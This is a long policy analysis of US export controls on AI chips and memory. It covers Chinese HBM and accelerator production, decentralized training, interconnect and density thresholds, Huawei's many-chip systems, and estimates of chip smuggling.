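Memory limits Chinese accelerator production more than anything else in 2026. Three companies make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that SK Hynix of South Korea took 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024.

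The most likely Chinese supplier of HBM is CXMT, which already sells a tenth of the world's ordinary computer memory by revenue. It has sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to Chinese chip designers, and in October 2026 it planned to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, so CXMT has to make roughly two to three and a half times as many chips to get the same number of working ones. One of the people who provided these figures said CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

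In September 2026 Huawei and three other Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as a shortage made memory more expensive. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as of late November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name, but nobody had publicly identified the manufacturer.

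Packaging is a much weaker chokepoint. TSMC leads here too, and each generation of its packages holds more dies and memory. But Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, so China has experienced engineers and large plants. The controls also don't cover most of the machines that bond one die on top of another. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, got 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter.

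Huawei hopes to use this strength to get around its weakness in lithography. It plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that two layers of coarse transistors fit into the area of one. The technique will reach Ascend chips in 2030 at the earliest. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic in 2028, starting from much denser layers. Stacking also makes the yield problem worse, because one bad die can ruin a good one. If 12 percent of large dies work and Huawei bonds them without testing first, only about 1 percent of pairs will have two working dies.

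### Foreign parts inside Chinese chips

Until recently, Huawei made accelerators much as C-DAC made computers, by assembling foreign-made parts. The research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910C and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for an intermediary, Sophgo, which passed them on to Huawei in breach of the export controls. SemiAnalysis calculated that the dies were enough to make 800,000 of the older, single-die Ascend 910B chips and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that Huawei had got more chips through this arrangement than from China's own factories.

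Chinese firms got most of their foreign memory legally. They knew a ban was coming because, as Patel complained in the ChinaTalk interview, the US government had signaled it for nine months. In the last months of 2024 they stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, each holding 16 gigabytes. A 910C needs 128 gigabytes, or eight stacks, so the stockpile could equip about 1.6 million chips before any packaging losses.

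These episodes show that controls on production can leak just as controls on computers did. A factory that no rival can copy is of limited use as a chokepoint if an intermediary can order from it, or if buyers have nine months to stockpile. But Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that the TSMC dies would last about nine more months. Once these stockpiles are gone, Huawei can make only as many accelerators as Chinese factories and continued smuggling allow.

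### How much China produces

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Year | Ascend accelerators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | Official statement, June 2025 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's production targets |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000–300,000 | Plenty of dies, but too little HBM |
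| SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder | 2025 | 805,000 | Includes stockpiled TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Includes foreign dies and memory |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | Continues the highest public estimates |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | Doubles the median case |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Adds up each source of memory |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether estimates count accelerators with foreign parts. Those with TSMC dies and Korean memory belong in an estimate of how many Huawei can sell, but not in an estimate of what China can make by itself. The two figures from SemiAnalysis show how much the answer depends on assumptions about memory.

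Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 groups the chips by the source of their memory. It consists of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DT chips with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 more with smuggled HBM. The figure of 240,000 now looks high, because Epoch assumed that CXMT would greatly expand its HBM production during the year.

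To compare these chips with Nvidia's, Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. An H100, Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both types come to about 540,000 H100-equivalents and the 910Cs add roughly 340,000, for a total of 880,000. Nvidia's estimated output in 2026 is 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents:

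$$\frac{880{,}000}{23{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.8\%$$

Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but even with their output, China produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing production, which implies a national total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 4.8 percent of Nvidia's output. The 80 percent estimate may be too high, because Tom's Hardware reports that all Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Epoch AI's figure for Huawei. But even if the other firms together produced as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, China's total would be less than 8 percent of Nvidia's.

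The gap is far wider without foreign memory and the slower substitute. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI attributes this roughly 200-fold gap to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and getting 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Together, these changes would leave a gap of about 100-fold, with Huawei at around 1 million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia at nearly 100 million.

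McGuire uses different assumptions but arrives at a similar proportion. In the median case Huawei produces less than 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027, and in the high case the figures are 4 percent and 2 percent. The dispute over how many Ascends exist therefore makes little difference to the comparison. The choice of measure matters somewhat more, because on memory bandwidth Huawei's share rises from 1.4 percent in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, even with Chinese HBM alone. Both comparisons use the chips' rated performance, which probably overstates Huawei's position because its software is weaker. Huawei is also linking thousands of Ascends into very large systems, but this can't increase the number of chips its suppliers make.

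Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Nvidia would profit from looser controls, so Huang has a reason to stress China's strength. The production figures fit McGuire's account much better.

### Whether denial speeds up substitution

Lewis's third objection to the controls was that they give China a reason to build its own industry. There is good evidence from 2026 that Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers. SMIC's second-quarter revenue was 36 percent higher than a year earlier, and James argues that the sanctions have given it a captive market. Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese firms will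 supply 86 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who consider the trend irreversible whatever the United States does.

A larger market share for Chinese chipmakers does not necessarily mean that China has more computing power. Suppose Chinese companies buy 60 chips from Nvidia and 40 equally good ones from Huawei. If Washington then blocks Nvidia's sales and Huawei's output stays the same, Huawei's share rises from 40 to 100 percent while the companies get 60 percent fewer chips. Forkast reports a Bernstein Research projection that Chinese production capacity will exceed domestic demand by 2028. That is hard to reconcile with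 the shortages and price increases of 2026, unless demand turns out much lower than Chinese AI companies now suggest.

A fair test would compare China's chip industry with the one it would have had without controls. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would have bought many EUV machines after 2019, with generous support from the Chinese government, and would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. CXMT would also have had better tools for making HBM. Western companies might have invested less, for fear that SMIC would drive down prices. This has already happened with older types of chip, where China could buy the tools it needed and expanded rapidly.

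Nobody can verify what SMIC would have done with EUV machines, and owning them doesn't guarantee success. Samsung and Intel had access to them and still fell behind TSMC. But Chinese firms expanded in older chips without being denied tools, which counts against Lewis's argument. Beijing also has its own reasons to favor domestic suppliers, so ending the American controls would not end its support for them. After President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, Chinese companies waited months for permission to order it, and could then do so only for certain institutions and uses. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese government torn between supporting its chipmakers and keeping its AI companies competitive.

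Lewis's argument is more convincing for chipmaking machines than for chips. If SMIC could buy whatever it wanted from ASML, it would have little reason to try a new Chinese machine, and a Chinese toolmaker would struggle to find its first customers. Controls with large gaps may be the worst option for Washington, since they alarm Chinese buyers without depriving them of machines. SemiAnalysis points out that SMIC and CXMT have received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools and still import essential chemicals.

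The controls have probably reduced the number of chips China can make in the 2020s while encouraging it to develop tools that could weaken the controls in the 2030s. How much they weaken depends partly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China can produce. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's output in 2026.

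## Whether weaker chips can be combined into a substitute

A buyer who can't get fast chips can try using a larger number of slow ones. Buyers did this in the 1990s, and it became one of the main reasons the thresholds stopped working. Whether it can also defeat the AI chip controls depends on how much data the chips must exchange while sharing a job and how many chips the buyer can get.

### How clusters got past the old thresholds

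In December 2000 GAO concluded that the computer controls were ineffective because they covered only individual machines. A Chinese or Russian buyer needed a license for a computer above 28,000 MTOPS. But engineers had linked computers that needed no license into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. The fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 were rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS each, so about eight of them had a combined rating equal to the limit, and about twenty equaled the most powerful clusters.

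Clustering was also cheap. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, according to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Some of the software was free on the internet, and universities around the world taught students how to program clusters. One Indian computing center advertised its own cluster design while on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction.

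A cluster was still worse than a single large machine with the same rating. Livermore found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Vendors of large machines supplied software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between disks and processors, while the staff of a homemade cluster had to do this by hand. Livermore expected the extra work to matter less in India and China, where skilled labor was cheap.

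The slow links between the computers were a more basic problem. *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 Stanford study, estimated that they were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated machine. Clusters of up to about 16 workstations could match integrated machines on many jobs, mainly those that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, where each workstation can work on its own pictures. Clusters did badly at weather prediction, because the weather in one region affects the next, so the machines have to keep exchanging results.

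The Stanford study also proposed that a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable component. In 1995 most clusters had no component that governments could easily control, because the workstations, the network and the software were all widely available. Five years later, officials and computer companies told GAO that controlling the networking equipment would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, because factories all over the world could make it.

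In an AI cluster, the accelerators and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them are the easiest components to control. Clustering therefore defeats the controls only if a barred buyer can get enough accelerators of some kind and they work well together.

### How much AI chips have to communicate

Developers usually train a large model by running several copies of it at once, each on its own group of chips and its own share of the data. At every step, each copy calculates a gradient for each of the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers. The gradient measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's errors. The copies then average their gradients so they all make the same adjustment and stay identical.

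Consider a model with 70 billion parameters. If each gradient takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, a copy produces 140 gigabytes of gradients at every step. It has to send these out and get the averages back, which makes about 280 gigabytes. Over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a common speed in AI data centers, and over a fast internet connection of 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes:

$$\frac{280 \times 8}{400} = 5.6 \text{ seconds} \qquad \frac{280 \times 8}{1} = 2{,}240 \text{ seconds} \approx 37 \text{ minutes}$$

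In a run of 100,000 steps, the transfers would take about a week over the data-center link and seven years over the internet. Real data centers take less time because each copy runs on many chips with their own links.

*Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay by Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, puts internet bandwidth at 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data center. This gap is wider than the one the Stanford team found between clusters and integrated machines in 1995. By the reasoning of 1995, loosely linked machines should be very poorly suited to AI training.

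But researchers have found ways to train models with much less communication. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each copy of the model trains alone for many steps, so the copies drift apart a little. They then measure how far each one has moved from their common starting point and take the average:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m\right)$$

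Here *M* is the number of copies, θ<sub>start</sub> is the set of parameters they all started with, and θ<sub>m</sub> is the set that copy *m* ended up with. DiLoCo uses the average movement Δ to update the shared model, as if it were an ordinary gradient. Every copy then starts again from the updated model. If the copies synchronize only every 500 steps, the 37-minute transfer averages out to about 4.5 seconds per step.

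Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo could run up to 500 training steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of quality. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tested the method on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and found that it did better than ordinary training while cutting communication by a factor of more than 100.

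The results get worse as the number of copies grows. Going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase has the same cost, a network of 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computing, as Epoch AI calculates:

$$1.5^{\log_8 10{,}000} \approx 1.5^{4.43} \approx 6$$

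A company that links a handful of large data centers would pay much less of this penalty than a network of thousands of volunteers.

DiLoCo also requires a very large transfer every 500 steps. A later version spreads this transfer out by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google researchers, describes the newest version, which also lets each copy train at its own speed. A central program collects updates from whichever copies are ready, without waiting for the rest, and gives more weight to copies that have processed more data.

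Dividing a cluster into independent groups could help a developer who has to make do with weaker chips, because chips of different generations can work on the same model without the slow ones holding up the fast ones. It also reduces the time lost to breakdowns, which become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 2.4 million has one every 13 seconds. In Google's simulations, a single tightly linked cluster of 2.4 million chips did useful work only 40 percent of the time, even when it could carry on without the failed chips. Dividing the cluster into 16 independent groups raised this to 86 percent. Google used only about a thousand physical chips, so the figures for millions of chips are predictions.

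### Training runs over the internet

The largest known training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants at a time trained it, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Their chips were therefore busy about 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent in INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a much smaller model.

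The participants saved time by compressing their updates heavily. They divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. They saved the rest and added it to later updates. Compared with sending every number in 32 bits, this reduced the data by a factor of

$$\frac{4096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} \approx 146$$

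The reported connection speeds don't quite fit these figures. A compressed update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes, and Lidin and colleagues assume participants could download at no more than 500 megabits per second. At that speed, downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The participants probably had faster connections, so the run may make training over ordinary internet links look easier than it is.

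Covenant-72B performs about as well as similar models trained in ordinary data centers. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for a Llama 2 model of nearly the same size that Meta released in 2023. But Covenant-72B was years behind the most advanced models when it was released.

The table compares four internet runs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so the last column is six times the product of the two columns before it.

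| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

Pluralis-8B is the smallest of the four but was trained on the most ordinary hardware. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 machines took part over 40 days, most with consumer graphics cards. Each machine held one part of the model and passed its results to a machine with the next part. For the same computing power, the network did 63 percent as much training as a conventional H100 cluster would. Larger models should suit this method better, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data the machines pass along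 but quadruples the arithmetic they do.

Training runs over the internet are still much smaller than frontier runs. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth as much computing as Grok 4, a leading model from xAI, and Covenant-72B is in the same range. Outsiders' estimates of how much computing the leading companies use may be too high, so the gap to some frontier models could be only a few hundredfold.

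The gap has been shrinking, because the computing used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days at its peak, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

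*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers from large companies that split a training run among several of their own data centers. The companies are the greater concern for export controls, and a Chinese technology company would be one of them, with good private links between a few big sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a huge run of this kind, across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google has already used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, without losing quality.

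Distance between data centers therefore probably won't stop a Chinese developer who has enough chips. But Covenant-72B doesn't show that weak chips are enough. Its participants did without an expensive interconnect between their sites, but they used B200s, which are controlled chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, seven and a half times the main control threshold.

### Why the interconnect limit failed

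The October 2022 rules tried to stop customers from combining chips into supercomputers by restricting chips with fast links to other chips. A chip needed a license only if it exceeded a processing limit equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Consumer graphics cards had much slower links, so the rule did not cover even the fast ones.

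A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering just one specification. Its A100 accelerator exceeded the processing limit and had an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed to 400, kept the processing speed the same, and sold the chip in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way. Nvidia made different compromises in the H20, a later chip for China.

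| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The H800 had less than half the interconnect speed of the H100, but programmers could work around much of the difference. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers avoided splitting each layer's arithmetic among several chips, a common technique that needs very fast links. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. These measures took a lot of skill, but the resulting model competed with the best American ones on many tests.

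In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect limit, so a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license however slow its links were. A company could still have designed smaller chips just below that threshold and sold more of them. The Bureau therefore added the limit on performance density to keep buyers from combining many small chips into an equally powerful system.

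Suppose a company designs a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimeters. The chip is below the main threshold, but its density of 6.7 exceeds the limit of 5.92, so it needs a license. To get below that limit with the same TPP, the company would have to enlarge the chip to more than 676 square millimeters, which would make each one more expensive. The 1990s rules had no comparable limit, and they rated each computer on an ordinary network separately.

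### What the H20's rating leaves out

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the 2023 limits. The lower tier of those limits covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is below the first TPP threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below the second density threshold. Its density is that low because it uses the same large die as the H100, 814 square millimeters.

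An H100 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20:

$$\frac{15{,}800}{2{,}368} \approx 6.7$$

This is a serious handicap for training. A developer would need almost seven H20s to replace each H100, and since an H20 uses up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, the H20s would consume nearly four times as much electricity. The largest data centers at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Matching one would take about 2 million H20s.

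Using more chips also means moving more data between them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with current technology, this makes training runs of more than 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations inefficient if they must finish within three months. A developer with weaker chips should reach such a limit in smaller runs, because it has to divide the same job among more chips.

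The H20 is much better at running a finished model. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, that means reading 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read its memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second and an H20 at 4,000, so the most they can write for a single user is:

$$\text{H100: } \frac{3{,}350}{70} \approx 48 \text{ tokens per second} \qquad \text{H20: } \frac{4{,}000}{70} \approx 57 \text{ tokens per second}$$

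The arithmetic for one token takes less than half a millisecond even on the H20, so the H100's faster arithmetic barely helps here. It becomes useful when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once and use them for everybody. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. The chip also has to read each user's conversation from memory, which favors the H20 somewhat, but the calculation leaves this out.

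Running models is also easy to divide among chips. Different users' questions are independent, so separate servers can answer them without communicating. In the 1995 study's terms, this kind of job suits a cluster.

The distinction between training and running a model has also become less sharp. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model to favor the better ones. Making the attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, and machines far apart can share it. In INTELLECT-2, a decentralized reinforcement learning run, making the attempts took four times as much computing as training on them, according to Epoch AI. A developer could use H20s to make the attempts and save its better chips for the training.

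TPP therefore understates how useful the H20 is. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, though it allowed sales again that summer. In 2000 a Defense Department official had already told GAO that the government might control computers by the bandwidth between processor and memory, because this distinguished real supercomputers from commodity machines.

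### Huawei's many-chip systems

Huawei has gone further than anyone else in making up for weak chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into one system. Nvidia's nearest equivalent at the time, the GB200 NVL72, had 72. Each Ascend is less than a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, but the Huawei system has more than five times as many. According to SemiAnalysis, the Huawei system can perform about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for the Nvidia system.

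| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 560 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei managed this because it is very good at networking, its original business. Nvidia's system fits into a single rack and uses short copper cables. Huawei's fills 16 racks, so it needs optical links, which use nearly 7,000 devices to turn electrical signals into light and back. The United States can therefore no longer easily withhold the interconnect, as officials said of networking equipment in 2000.

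The main drawback is energy use. The CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's system. SemiAnalysis argues that this matters less in China than in the United States, because China has been adding power plants quickly. An American company that had to wait years for a grid connection would find the system much less attractive.

In September 2025 Huawei announced a far larger system for the end of 2026, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 of its newer Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, the system Nvidia planned for 2026. This comparison makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because Nvidia's customers can also link many systems together. By Huawei's own count, its system needs 57 times as many accelerators as Nvidia's to reach 6.7 times the computing power. The comparison also leaves out Huawei's weaker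 software.

Large systems also use a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part that China has the most trouble making. The CloudMatrix contains about twice as much HBM as Nvidia's system for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 now looks high, and even that many would fill only 29 SuperPoDs. Matching one of the 300,000-H100 data centers of 2025 would take about a third of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the Ascends of 2026. In 2000, by contrast, a buyer could match the threshold with about eight processors, of a kind that factories were making by the tens of thousands every month.

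## Tracking chips after they are sold or rented

A Chinese company that can't get enough accelerators from Chinese factories can still use American ones by buying chips smuggled into China or renting chips that stay in another country. Whether governments can prevent this depends on how well they and the vendors can track a chip after its first sale. The six factors in the 1995 Stanford study concern this kind of tracking.

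### The six factors applied to AI chips

Customers often buy advanced accelerators in servers of eight. The table compares a server of eight H100s with the Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge, part of a series that the Stanford team judged uncontrollable in 1995, and with a cluster that matches the largest data centers at the end of 2025.

| Factor | PowerChallenge, 1995 | Server of eight H100s | Cluster of 300,000 H100s |
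|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One cabinet | Fits in a van | Needs about 375 megawatts before cooling |
| Age | New models every year or two | New models every year or two | Same chips, but slow to move |
| Scalability | 2 to 18 processors | Owner can add more servers | Needs more buildings and power |
| Units in the field | Several thousand | Hundreds of thousands | A few |
| Dealer network | Large | Large | Mostly big direct orders |
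| Entry price | $128,000 | About $200,000 | About $7.5 billion for the chips |

AI chips do worst on the number of units in the field. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026 works out to more than 16,000 a day. In 1995, even the most optimistic vendors expected to lose track of their machines once there were several thousand of them. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second.

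The entry price is low as well. Two cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a server maker's price of about $25,000 per H100, or $200,000 for a server of eight. That is roughly $100,000 in 1995 dollars, less than the price of the smallest PowerChallenge. A single server is also easy to move. It is too heavy for one person to lift, and its chips draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, but it doesn't need a special building.

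The H100 roughly fitted the Stanford team's two-year rule for when a machine becomes uncontrollable. Nvidia launched it in 2022, and in August 2024 a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell controlled chips. The B200 reached the Chinese market much faster. Nvidia began shipping it in volume around the start of 2025, and by July the Financial Times was describing it as the most sought-after and widely available model there. Smugglers were supplying new chips, so buyers didn't have to wait for used ones.

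Nvidia's dealer network makes tracking harder. It sells many of its chips to server makers, such as Supermicro and Dell, which sell to cloud companies and distributors. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) adds that AI chip companies typically lack the defense industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington.)

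Scalability is the only problem on which the comparison is mixed. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) recounts a report that China had hundreds of American machines above the 2,000-MTOPS limit because buyers had ordered them at about 1,900 and added circuit boards. The owner of an accelerator can't upgrade it past the threshold this way, because the manufacturer fixes its speed. But the owner can add servers to a cluster, and the vendor may not know.

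A single AI server is at least as hard to control as the PowerChallenge was. The two are similar in price and in how vendors sell them, but there are far more AI servers.

### How many chips smugglers bring into China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers simulated smuggling through small resellers and through cloud companies that buy in bulk, repeating the simulation thousands of times with random values for uncertain inputs such as order sizes. Smuggled chips probably made up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, though the share could have been from 1 to 40 percent.

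Epoch AI's newer estimate covers chips smuggled through the end of 2025 and uses two methods. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say are missing or diverted, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these allegations may be wrong, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, most smuggling probably goes undetected. A simplified version of the calculation is:

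$$\text{smuggled} = \frac{\text{alleged} \times \text{share that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

Epoch AI's middle assumption is that 25 percent of diverted computing power is detected. If half of the 282,000 alleged chips reached China, the estimated total is 141,000 / 0.25, or 564,000. With a detection rate of 80 percent, the total falls to 176,000, and with 10 percent it rises to 1.4 million. The full model gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

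Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese market, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sells, anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

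By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They equal three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, had earlier estimated smuggling at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a similarly wide range. The two estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because Zakaria built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI modeled Chinese dealers in much the same way as CNAS.

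Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at the average price in the largest smuggling case. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify universities and research institutions that bought restricted chips directly.

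AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a higher figure from SemiAnalysis, whose data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Amazon's H100 cluster uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of an additional year.

Export controls can raise chip prices even when smugglers evade them. Smuggled chips may cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. But in September 2024 the Financial Times found that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

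### The main prosecutions

The largest American case concerns Supermicro, a server maker in California. By April 2026 federal prosecutors had indicted several of its employees, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of the servers went to China in April and May 2025. They also allege that the intermediary lacked the capacity to use most of what it bought. No court had ruled on these allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate.

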